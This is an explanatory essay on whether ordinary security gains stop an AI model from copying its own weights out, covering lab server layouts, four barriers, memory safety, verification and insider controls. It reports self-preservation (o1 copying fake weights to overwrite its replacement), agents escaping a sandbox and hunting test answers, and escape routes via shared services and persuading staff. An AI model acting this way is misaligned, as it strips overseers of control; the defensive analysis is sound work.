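# Does better cybersecurity in general stop an AI model from copying itself out?

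## Model weights, self-exfiltration and where security measures apply

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the long and costly process of adjusting these numbers. After training, anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or help from the company that made it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The companies behind the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models over the internet.

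Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, without permission, to computers its developer does not control. A chatbot that only returns text cannot move a file, so self-exfiltration concerns agents, which are models that use tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Computer security is improving for unrelated reasons. Whether those improvements would also stop self-exfiltration, or whether a developer needs defences built for the purpose, depends on where the weights are stored and what separates them from outside networks.

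### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer whose weights have leaked still has them and may not notice the leak. Jan Leike, then one of the heads of alignment research at OpenAI, built an argument on this in his newsletter in 2023, and the forum post *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes the core of it. His rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once the model runs on someone else's servers, the developer can only contact their owner, who may not answer, and legally owning the model helps little in the short run. Backups are so easy to make that finding all of them is nearly hopeless.

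Leike concluded that the ability to self-exfiltrate deserves attention whatever the model's inclinations. A model that cannot get out stays under control even if its developer has misjudged its goals. Once it can get out, the developer depends on having trained it not to leave, which is much harder to verify.

He also noticed that a model has to be more capable to get past tighter defences, so one that does escape could do more harm afterwards. This is a selection effect and no argument against tight defences, since the same model could have escaped through weak ones too.

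Leike expected an escaped model to fall behind the frontier because it would lack the chips and research skill to build a successor. He thought it would settle for something like petty crime to pay its cloud bills. This part of his reasoning is less convincing now. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists automated AI research among the things an adversary could do with exfiltrated weights, and a state or rival company that obtained the copy might well have the chips.

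### How a lab's systems are usually divided

An AI agent normally runs on three servers, according to *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. The inference server holds the model's weights and computes its outputs. The scaffold server runs the scaffold, an ordinary program that manages the agent and keeps the record of its task. The execution server runs the agent's commands.

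A task goes round these machines in a loop:

1. A user gives the task to the scaffold, which adds instructions and background material and sends the text to the inference server.
2. The inference server returns an output that contains, say, a command.
3. The scaffold picks out the command and passes it to the execution server, which runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep whatever runs there away from other systems.
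4. The scaffold adds the result to its record and queries the inference server again, until the task is finished.

Every command passes through the scaffold before it runs, and Redwood Research considers this the natural place for a check. A weaker but more trusted model can rate the command. Depending on the rating, the scaffold runs the command, holds it for a human to review, or discards it and gets another.

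In this layout, an agent can fully control the machine where its commands run without having any special access to its own weights. Redwood Research gives the example of an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and working on a laptop. The weights stay in Anthropic's data centre, and the laptop has no better access to that data centre than any outsider's computer.

The separation is not always this clean. Small set-ups often run the scaffold and the agent's commands on one machine, which matters little for the security of the weights. Some research probably requires weights on the execution server itself, which matters more. Redwood Research advises labs to send ordinary queries through the shared inference service instead, because a lab can monitor that service, whereas anyone who has the weights file can by default use it however they like. An agent that does a lab's engineering may also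 write code that the lab later installs on the inference or scaffold servers, which gives the agent some indirect influence over machines it cannot log in to.

The exact layout at each lab is not public. Redwood Research infers the pattern from common practice and published descriptions of tests. Delaney and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

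### Events that resemble self-exfiltration

People can also take the weights. Delaney and colleagues treat unauthorised copying as one harm with two possible sources, a rogue human and a rogue AI. The damage is much the same either way, since the new holder can retrain the safeguards away, but the warning signs differ. For staff, a lab would look at vetting and records of security violations. For a model, it would look at tests that tempt the model to misbehave and studies of its internal workings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless classes both as insider threats and lists "(self-)exfiltration" by models as one form. An insider here is a person or agent that has legitimate access and could misuse it. Leike had already described a mixed case, in which someone inside or outside the lab instructs a model to copy itself out.

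Leaving a sandbox is different from self-exfiltration, though headlines tend to conflate the two. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, use "escape" for models that got out of internal testing and broke into other companies' systems. In such an escape, commands that should have affected only an isolated machine reach the internet. The weights may never leave the inference server, and the agent halts when that server stops responding.

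An agent whose scaffold runs on a stranger's computer may look from outside as though the model has moved there, but it also depends on the developer's servers as long as its outputs come from them. The developer can stop the agent by refusing its requests, provided somebody notices them. Refusing requests does not stop a copy that runs on its own weights. A rogue internal deployment, where a model runs inside its developer's own data centre without authorisation or oversight, also does not require the weights to leave.

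### The four barriers

To run a copy of itself on outside computers, a model must get past the defender at four points. It must gain access to its weights, get them in readable form, move them out of the developer's network, and find somewhere to run the copy.

Access to the weights depends mostly on how servers are separated and on who or what has permission to open the file. Encryption determines whether the file is readable. A lab can store weights so that the file is useless without a key, but the chips that run the model have to work with the decrypted numbers, so encryption protects a stored copy better than one in use.

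The size of a model's weights file helps defenders stop the model from sending it out. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a network or machine in a given time. With a limit of ten gigabytes a day, sending out that file would take 200 days. Redwood Research adds that inference servers have no reason to open outgoing connections, and that even an agent with internet access hardly needs enough upload capacity to send out its weights. The limit also has to cover indirect routes. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents left a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI conceded that blocking direct internet access had not been enough, because the agents could reach shared services that were connected to the internet.

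A copied model needs a large number of specialised chips to run on, and their owner must either rent them out or fail to notice their use. Cloud companies and other owners of computers largely control this barrier, and the lab has little influence over it.

Since all four barriers have to fail, even mediocre ones could add up to a strong defence. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. But if a single administrator account controls the weights, the keys and the network rules, those three barriers act as one, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its incident and now calls for overlapping, independent controls, because nobody should assume that any single control is fully robust.

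### General security gains and lab-specific controls

General security gains are improvements that people across society make for ordinary reasons. Programmers move to memory-safe languages, which rule out a large class of errors in how programs use memory. Companies adopt better logins and anomaly detection, which automatically searches activity records for unusual behaviour. They also install patches, which are software makers' fixes for flaws, more quickly. This shortens the time for which a known flaw stays open. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so it has no patch, and faster patching does not help until someone finds and reports it. OpenAI's agents used both known flaws and zero-days.

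After that incident, OpenAI reported to JFrog the flaws its agents had found in JFrog's widely sold software-package service, and helped check the patches. Any other organisation that runs the product and installs the patches is also safer, even if it has never used an AI model.

Lab-specific controls are measures that an AI developer builds to protect weights or to restrict its own models inside its infrastructure. For example, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the models concerned into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began to change the encryption keys. These steps do not make banks or hospitals more secure, and improving software in general would not have accomplished them. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights on five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the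 most capable states.

Some general security measures also depend on decisions made inside the AI lab. One is least privilege, an old principle that any company can apply, which means giving each user, program or agent only the access its task requires. To apply it to a research agent, someone inside the lab has to decide what the agent's task requires. Until July 2026, OpenAI let many of its research workloads share a single credential.

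### Whether any model has copied its weights out

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that a frontier model has copied its weights to computers outside its developer's control, though models have attempted it in staged tests. Willison, in *OpenAI o1 System Card*, quotes a 2024 result for OpenAI's o1 model. When o1 came across planted memos describing it as misaligned and due for replacement, it tried in 2% of cases to copy fake weights presented as its own and overwrite the new model. The result gives some indication of what a model might try, but doesn't show whether a lab's real defences would have held.

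Nobody has shown that no such copying has ever happened, which is a much stronger claim. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer would need a full list of where the copies of the weights were, complete records of outgoing traffic from every machine that held them, and some assurance that the agents had not tampered with those records. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that the weights of the models involved were locked down by July 23. It then identified one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29. A careful company would lock down its weights whether or not a copy had left, so the lockdown is not evidence either way.

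Outside review has not settled the matter. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, examined the models' behaviour during the attack on Hugging Face but excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is the part of the episode most directly relevant to the weights.

The agents probably did not copy any weights out, although an unnoticed copy remains possible. If OpenAI divides its servers in the usual way, the agents' commands ran on different machines from the ones that held the weights. OpenAI also says the agents were looking for answers to their test questions, which a copy of their own weights would not have contained. Legal reporting duties add only a little assurance, because California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a developer can report only what it has detected.

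## The view that ordinary security improvements carry over

A model without permission to copy its weights has to break in to get them, and it faces the same operating systems, logins and network rules as a human thief. If the defenses that stop thieves also stop models, a lab that keeps up with good general security practice gets most of its protection against self-exfiltration without building defenses specifically against it.

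### How far thieves and escaping models face the same defences

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies how well AI models can attack computer systems, and earlier helped build Anthropic's security team. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, he described protecting model weights as an ordinary corporate security problem on a large scale, with many engineers and servers that could be attacked. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how similar the defences against thieves and against an escaping model would be. Ladish said they overlap a good deal but also differ a good deal.

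The first overlap he named is defence against insiders. A lab already has to guard against employees who are bribed or threatened and contractors who took the job under false pretences, so it tries to ensure that no single person can take the weights. A model might also try to get out by winning over an employee, and the same precaution would force it to win over several. Similarly, researchers who design controls for untrustworthy models want to divide permissions so that no single system has enough access to copy the weights, as careful companies already do with their staff.

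Ladish listed log monitoring as a difference, but as he explains it, it sounds more like an overlap. Defenders search their logs for odd activity because they don't know where an intruder will turn up, and he hoped the same search would catch a model doing something it shouldn't. It is harder to say whether it would catch a model that misuses its own permissions.

In some ways a model is worse placed than a thief. A thief works from his own computers, where he can practise for months on a bought copy of the software he means to attack, without the lab seeing. A model that hasn't yet escaped runs only on the lab's servers, and the lab can record its commands and switch it off. But the model has one advantage, which is that its commands often start on a machine inside the lab's network that a thief would first have to reach. Defences at the network's outer edge, such as filters on incoming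 email, don't stop it.

Persuasion was the difference that worried Ladish most. Filan objected that labs already have to worry about planted spies. Ladish replied that a spy can rarely talk several colleagues into helping, but a model might be able to, and the staff who study it have to read what it writes. He thought technical controls "basically fall apart" against a model that can do this. He suggested that a superhuman hacker might be easier to contain, because a lab can disconnect its machines from outside networks and add enough other layers of security that even a supply of zero-days would not get the model out. He knew of no equally dependable defence against persuasion.

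Ladish presented this as speculation. His preferred remedy was to increase the number of people a model would have to persuade before it could do serious damage. Companies take the same precaution against bribery, so the overlap argument still partly holds here. But a company that requires two signatures to guard against one corrupt employee may need more than two to guard against a very persuasive model.

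### What better general security has achieved

Ladish recalled that home computers regularly caught viruses when he was young. He credited better operating systems and automatic updates for making such infections much rarer now, and said "the security waterline has risen". But computers also run far more software than they used to, which gives attackers more to exploit, and the most capable states have improved as fast as the defences. He thought those states could still get into almost anything if they spent enough on it.

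On this view, general security improvements work by making attacks more expensive. Ladish guessed that a zero-day in Google's Chrome browser might cost a million dollars to develop. An attacker who uses it also risks losing it, since Google will patch the flaw once somebody notices the attack. Most criminals can't afford such an exploit, and states have to be selective about where they use one.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast extracts, that security doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. If a state needs several more months to steal a model, the lab may have a better one by then, and a difficult operation gives the thieves more chances to make mistakes. Karnofsky, who says he is not a security expert, adds that security is a mature field,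 and that much of the work is getting companies to do what everyone already knows they should.

His argument about delay also applies to models, since every extra step gives the lab another chance to notice. His argument about price applies less well. A buyer pays roughly a million dollars for scarce human expertise, but a model that can find flaws supplies that expertise itself, and the lab pays for the computing time. OpenAI's agents found and used zero-days in 2026, so a defence that relies on the high price of zero-days is weaker against models than it was against criminals in 2024.

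### Whether commercial interest is enough

Supporters of this view can add that labs need little urging to protect model weights, because weights are among the most expensive things an AI company owns and a thief can use them at once. Ladish contrasted them with the stolen plans of the F-35 fighter jet, which were useful to the thieves but did not let them print out an aircraft.

Ladish nevertheless doubted that self-interest would make labs as secure as they need to be. He thought OpenAI could lose the weights of its best model and remain a very successful company, because it would still have its engineers and would soon train the next model. A fault that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats was embarrassing but did not hurt revenue. Filan added that if North Korea obtained the weights of a model it could not have bought anyway, the developer would lose almost nothing,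 however much harm followed.

Strict security also makes everyday work harder. Ladish pointed out that star researchers, who can choose their employer, probably don't want to move to an isolated site in the desert. In 2024 he placed the leading labs between SL2 and SL3 on RAND's scale, meaning they could probably keep out most opportunists and many criminal groups but not capable states. That estimate is now old, but the reasoning behind it still seems sound, because a company weighs its own losses from a theft, and most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

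Commercial motives may even weaken a lab's defenses against self-exfiltration. A lab loses little by keeping outsiders out of its systems, but it gets more work from its own agents by giving them access to more systems.

### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages are the general improvement with the best published evidence. A program keeps its data in blocks of memory. In C and C++, the older languages used for most operating systems, the programmer must ensure that the program stays within each block and doesn't use a block after releasing it. Mistakes are easy to make. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of a block and overwrites whatever lies next to it. In a use-after-free error, it keeps using a released block, which may now hold something else. An attacker who can trigger such an error may be able to read secrets or take control of the program.

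A press release from the NSA (2025), the US signals-intelligence agency, names three safeguards that memory-safe languages have built in:

- Bounds checking compares each access with the size of the block and stops the program if the access falls outside it.
- Automatic memory management releases a block only when nothing needs it any more. Java does this while the program runs. Rust, a newer language meant for the same jobs as C++, applies strict rules before the program runs and rejects code that breaks them.
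- Data race prevention keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same moment with unpredictable results.

The press release accompanied joint guidance from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of flaw. The agencies don't ask anyone to rewrite everything, since new code in a safe language can work alongside old code in an unsafe one. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes their acknowledgment that the older languages "remain practical necessities" in some places.

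Google has tried this approach on Android. The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Over roughly the same period, their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%, according to the security company ThreatDown. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

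Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, while Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

One flaw is very little to base a rate on, but even if Google had found six, the rate would be 1.2 per million lines, some 800 times lower than for C and C++. A fairer objection is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. That could shrink the gap, but a gap this large is unlikely to close.

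The one flaw also shows why Google keeps other defences. It was a buffer overflow, which Rust normally prevents except in code that programmers mark as "unsafe" so that it can do things the language otherwise forbids, such as dealing directly with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had placed guard areas around the affected memory, so an overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker anything to use.

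Google's switch to Rust also made development easier, which gives other companies a reason to adopt the language even if they care little about security. Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to withdraw medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

Memory safety does not prevent other kinds of errors. If a permission rule mistakenly lets every employee open the weights file, a program written in Rust will still enforce that rule. Rust also doesn't help if an administrator leaves a storage system open to the internet, or if an intruder logs in with a stolen password. The Android figures give a rough idea of how many other flaws remain. If the 223 memory flaws were 76% of the total in 2019, there were about 70 flaws of other kinds. If the later count of memory flaws was close to 50, at 24% of the total, there were about 150 of other kinds. The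 counts may not match exactly, and some of the increase may come from people looking harder. Still, other flaws do not seem to have declined along with the memory errors. Android's updates for November 2026 fixed more than 200 flaws, according to *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). The worst of them let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user.

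The code that a lab would most like to be memory-safe is among the last to change. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, is often what separates a sandboxed agent from the rest of its machine. Most AI servers run Linux, whose kernel is still mostly written in C. Android's own version of Linux gained its first Rust driver for everyday use only in a recent release, and Google and its partners are still working on one for graphics chips.

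### Proofs about software

Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. In formal verification, a developer writes a precise specification of what the code should do, then proves mathematically that the code always does it, "even on weird edge cases", as Kleppmann (2025) puts it in *Prediction*. A program called a proof checker confirms every step of the proof.

The small operating-system kernel seL4 has the longest record. Its developers finished their main proof in 2009 and report that nobody has since found a case where the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code depart from the specification. They have found defects in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, which suggests that the proofs are partly responsible for this record. They have also proved that, in certain configurations, one application cannot read or change another's data without authorisation.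 A lab would want much the same guarantee between an agent's sandbox and a program that holds model weights.

The guarantee depends on how people set up the system. If an administrator gives two applications write access to each other, the kernel will allow each to change the other's data, exactly as specified. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists further assumptions. The hardware must work as described, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code and a few hundred lines of low-level code must be correct. The proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing channels, in which a secret leaks through how long an operation takes.

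seL4's proofs assume that devices which access memory directly are either absent or well behaved, and its developers say that the drivers for such devices need verification too. The chips that run AI models typically access memory directly, so a lab could not get the proofs' guarantee just by installing a verified kernel.

Proving software correct used to require so much expert labour that few companies attempted it. AI is changing this quickly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs under strict checks. It completed all 318 tasks in one collection, where earlier AI provers had completed only about one in eight.

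Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel used in operating-systems courses. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel. They had to design the overall plan and much of the specification, but they did not have to read the agents' proofs, because the checker would have rejected a faulty one. Their theorem does not yet guarantee that one program cannot leak data to another, the property that would matter most for keeping model weights secret.

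Ordinary systems are also hard to verify because of their size. The proof for xv6 takes about 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. Ladish and Heim put the Linux kernel at over 20 million lines in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. At the same ratio, a proof for Linux would need nearly five billion lines. This calculation is crude, and AI agents may well lower the ratio, but for now it makes more sense to verify small components that guard something valuable.

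When proofs become easy to produce, the specification becomes the weak point. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that an AI model can safely propose any number of bad proofs because the checker will reject them, but people still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes thirteen flaws in two encryption libraries with formal proofs: nine in code that the proofs did not cover, and four in the specifications and proofs themselves. Cryspen, which develops one of the libraries, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that proofs do not yet cover all of its code, and says that it documents which parts they do cover. A lab that buys "verified" software should therefore ask which statements the supplier has proved, and about which parts.

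Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks formal verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, gives digital signatures that resist quantum computers as one example. Weight protection has a few such goals. For example, "Only the inference service may read this file" is a short rule, and a proof that a small gatekeeper program enforces it would be valuable. The lab would still have to decide who may change the inference service.

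### Permissions, logins and networks

Least privilege, phishing-resistant logins and network segmentation limit what an attacker gains from a flaw that defenders haven't found yet, so they complement cleaner code.

Under least privilege, an agent that fixes the company website gets no permission to open the weights file, because its job doesn't require it. If someone hijacks that agent, or the agent itself misbehaves, it has less access to misuse. But keeping permissions narrow takes constant effort, because employees ask for more access when they get stuck and rarely ask to give it back. Over a few years, a company can end up with hundreds of accounts that can open far more than anyone intended.

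Logins matter because, according to Ladish and Heim, human operators are generally the weakest part of a computing system. They mention attackers who trick people into revealing login details (phishing), steal the phone numbers that receive login codes, or deceive the help-desk staff who reset passwords. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over accounts including those of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Ladish and Heim count strong multi-factor logins, which require something besides a password, among the easy improvements.

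Phishing-resistant authentication works without a code that a person could give away. The employee's device stores a secret key. When the employee logs in, the website sends a new random number, and the device uses the key to sign it together with the website's address. A fake website has a different address, so the signature it receives won't work on the real one. This also protects against some of the persuasion that Ladish feared, because the employee has no code to reveal, but a model could still try to persuade the employee to copy the file.

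These logins protect people's accounts better than they protect programs. An automated program usually identifies itself with a stored credential, because nobody is there to touch a security key. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one such credential until July 2026, and better staff logins would not have made it safer to share.

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, so that a break-in in one zone does not give access to the rest. A lab could put the machines that run agents' commands in one zone and the inference servers in another, and allow only text requests and answers between them. A model that took full control of its own machine would still have no direct route to the weights. The main weakness is services that several zones share, such as the internal store from which programmers fetch software packages, because an intruder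 may be able to use a flaw in one to move between zones. OpenAI's incident involved shared services of this kind.

### When the model already has access

The overlap argument depends on the model having no legitimate access to its weights. Customers' agents have no such access, and neither do research agents whose commands run on a separate server. A lab that would stop a thief of equal skill would probably stop these agents too.

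The assumption fails when an agent's task gives it access to the weights, which may happen if it is researching them or maintaining the inference servers. Such an agent doesn't need a software flaw or a stolen password to reach the weights, so memory-safe code, patches and better logins don't stop it from reaching them. It may not need to break encryption either, since weights in use are already decrypted.

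In that case, two of the four barriers are gone before the model has done anything wrong. If the barriers are independent and each fails one time in ten, the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. The lab then depends on limits to outgoing data and on the difficulty of finding somewhere to run the copy.

Some of what companies have learned about employees who misuse legitimate access also applies to AI agents. For example, a rule that two people must approve any transfer of the weights would restrain an agent too. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be corrupt at the same time. But two agents running on the same model may well make the same choice, so approval from a second copy adds little. At least one approval should come from a person or a different model.

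How much general security improvements help stop a model from copying itself out depends on how much access labs give their agents, as well as on the quality of their software. A lab with excellent software could still lose much of the benefit by letting its agents take over maintaining its servers.

Nobody has measured how much each general security measure would hinder a model, so the ratings below are judgements. They apply to a model that starts without access to its weights, at a lab that has implemented the measure properly.

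| General measure | Access to the weights | Weights in readable form | A way out for the data | A place to run the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Partial: fewer flaws in sandboxes and servers | Partial: fewer errors that expose keys in memory | Partial: fewer flaws in network software | Partial: fewer computers to hijack, but renting one requires no flaw |
| Faster patching | Partial: closes known flaws but not zero-days | Partial: closes known flaws in key storage | Partial: closes known flaws in shared services | Partial: protects only owners who install the patches |
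| Formal verification | Partial: can prove isolation, so far mostly in small systems | Partial: can prove that encryption code is correct, but not that the right people hold the key | Partial: can prove that a small gateway enforces its rules | No help: very few outside computers run verified systems |
| Least privilege | Strong: most agents get no permission to open the file | Strong: few accounts can use the key | Partial: few programs may connect to the internet, but shared services remain | Partial: limits what a hijacked cloud account can start |
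| Phishing-resistant logins | Partial: protect staff accounts but not programs' credentials | Partial: protect the staff accounts that control keys | Partial: protect the staff accounts that control network rules | Partial: protect cloud customers' accounts but do not prevent paid rental |
| Network segmentation | Strong: no direct route from the agent's machine to the weights | No help: does not affect encryption | Strong: outgoing data must pass a few points where the lab can cap it | No help: ends at the edge of the lab's network |
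| Anomaly detection | Partial: may reveal unusual requests for the file | Partial: may reveal unusual use of keys | Partial: a large transfer stands out, a slow one much less | Partial: a cloud company may notice unusual use of its chips |

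## The view that a model inside the lab needs controls of its own

An AI agent that works for a lab has valid credentials, runs code as part of its job, and starts behind the firewalls and login pages that stop outsiders. In these respects it is more like an employee than an intruder. People who hold this view conclude that a lab could keep out every outside attacker and still have little protection against its own models.

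### The agent as an insider

Delaney and colleagues write that models in internal use, and the employees who work with them, can often reach training infrastructure, security controls, private code, model weights and the systems that test models for safety. They expect this access to widen as labs automate their research, because a model that runs experiments needs the lab's code and chips.

Personnel security deals with employees who misuse such access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask how much of it would work on AI. Martin once headed the British government's protective-security agency, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. Their definition of an insider is based on betrayed trust, and they point out that it still works if "entity" replaces "person". In their view, conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attacks on AI systems but cannot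 solve the problem of AI insiders.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about models that work in US government agencies. The official US definition of insider risk covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", which suits models because nobody has to settle whether a model has intentions. An agent that copies weights to an outside server because it misread an instruction has caused the same leak as one that meant to escape. However, most of the official rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing insider programmes may not cover models.

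Pistillo and her or his co-authors' phrase for the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

That description goes too far, because models differ from staff in ways that decide which controls work.

The evidence of AI insiders was also thin when Martin and Mercer wrote. Their examples include a small robot that talked twelve showroom robots into following it, and language models that cheat at blackjack. They concede that such cases have innocent explanations, and say that hardly anyone was looking for better examples. Their argument therefore rests much more on the access that agents have than on a record of misuse.

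### What carries over from personnel security

Limiting access carries over most directly. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting weights, explained why even trusted staff should rarely have access. Suppose a lab has 50 employees and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The lab should therefore expect a leak, even though it has good reason to trust each employee.

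Separation of duties, where nobody can complete a sensitive action alone, greatly improves these odds. If each employee has a 2% chance of being corrupt and copying the model requires two of them, the chance that both people in a given pair are corrupt is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Labs can apply the same rule to agents if the two approvals are independent.

Continued review of employees also applies to models. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned against their employer after they joined, so screening at hiring would have missed them. A model's behaviour can also change after deployment if it meets new data, its developers keep rewriting its instructions, or an outsider plants instructions in something it reads. An upgrade can bring in new training data without the scrutiny the first version received.

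Pistillo and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and to have a procedure for withdrawing that access quickly. This seems sensible for a lab too, because a team that depends on an agent for its daily work will find it hard to set a fair threshold during an incident.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In a background check, an employer can confirm a candidate's identity, look for a criminal record and ask about debts, but none of these checks has a direct equivalent for a model. Martin and Mercer suggest that the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities could serve as a sort of CV, and that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

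Testing is the most promising substitute. A lab can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations in a day, which no employer can do with a candidate. But good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour at work. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date, and later safety training did not reliably remove this deceptive behaviour. They also admit that only limited evidence supports personnel security itself, so labs would be adapting methods that nobody has fully proved on people.

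Deterrence is weaker still against a model. Employees who know that their employer records every use of the weights may hesitate to steal them, because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, but it is unclear what a comparable penalty for a model would be. A lab could threaten to replace the model, but that could give it a motive to copy itself. In the staged test of OpenAI's o1 described earlier, the set-up in which the model sometimes tried to copy itself included memos about replacement. Martin and Mercer would instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate a model, which would not deter a model that acts on its own.

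Many workplace controls also assume that a thief works at human pace, needing days to find the right files, and that somebody may notice odd behaviour in the meantime. RAND (2024) cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. An AI agent can take many steps before anyone reads an alert. One remedy is to require a delay. At its fourth security level, RAND calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that guards the weights. RAND meant this for attackers who take over several employees' devices overnight, but it would restrain a fast agent equally well.

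Finally, a lab may run thousands of copies of the same model, whereas an employee is only one person. This changes Nevo's calculation, which treats every person's choice as independent. If 50 copies always make the same choice, the chance that any of them leaks the file stays at 2% rather than rising to 64%. But the chance that two copies both approve a bad request is also 2%, 50 times the chance for two independent employees. Real copies are probably somewhere between identical and independent, since they work on different tasks and read different things. The lab does have an advantage over an ordinary employer, because it can suspend every copy at once by shutting down the service that runs them.

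### Fewer ways to reach the weights

The controls best suited to agents work regardless of the agent's motives. Several of them make it harder to get access to the weights, which is the first barrier to a model copying itself out.

At the third level of its scale, RAND recommends that a lab keep its weights in a few centrally managed places and stop employees from making extra copies. Even authorised users should not be able to read the weights freely. Most would only send questions to the model and receive answers. Researchers who need more could run their own code in an environment that caps output, or work directly with the weights on a network with no outside connections. RAND suggests that at most 100 people have capped access, 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies.

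The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these numbers. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The limits also cover only people, which is now a problem. If 50 researchers each run 20 agents that inherit their permissions, the lab has 1,000 more users with access and still meets the limit.

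A newer draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), deals with this partly by separating AI models' research experiments from the machines that work directly with the weights. Those machines sit in isolated zones called "weight enclaves", where code must pass tests and carry an approved digital signature before it can run. The models run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, so a misbehaving agent would have to get into an enclave to reach the weights. Some research has to stay inside because it needs the weights, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the study of a model's internal workings. An agent that helps with either would have to work through code that somebody has approved.

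Approval by two people is the best-known control of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's version, in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. The physical key also helps against a model, since a program cannot pick it up. Applying the same rule to encryption keys and network settings also strengthens the second and third barriers.

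The second approver has to be somebody who actually reads the request. In the same document, Anthropic reports that it uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to save staff time, but it also gives a model a small part in the approval process, and the lab will be under pressure to expand that part as its agents write more code.

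Agents should also have separate identities. RAND's scale limits account sharing among employees even at its lowest level. An agent with its own identity leaves its own trail in the access records, and the lab can withdraw its permissions without stopping hundreds of other jobs. Until July 2026, OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential, which made it harder to trace one agent's actions or withdraw its permissions alone.

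*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked the areas where progress would matter most. Detailed permission systems for agents came third in importance. Threat models of AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure came fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services, so the ranking is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of what works.

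### Encryption in storage and in use

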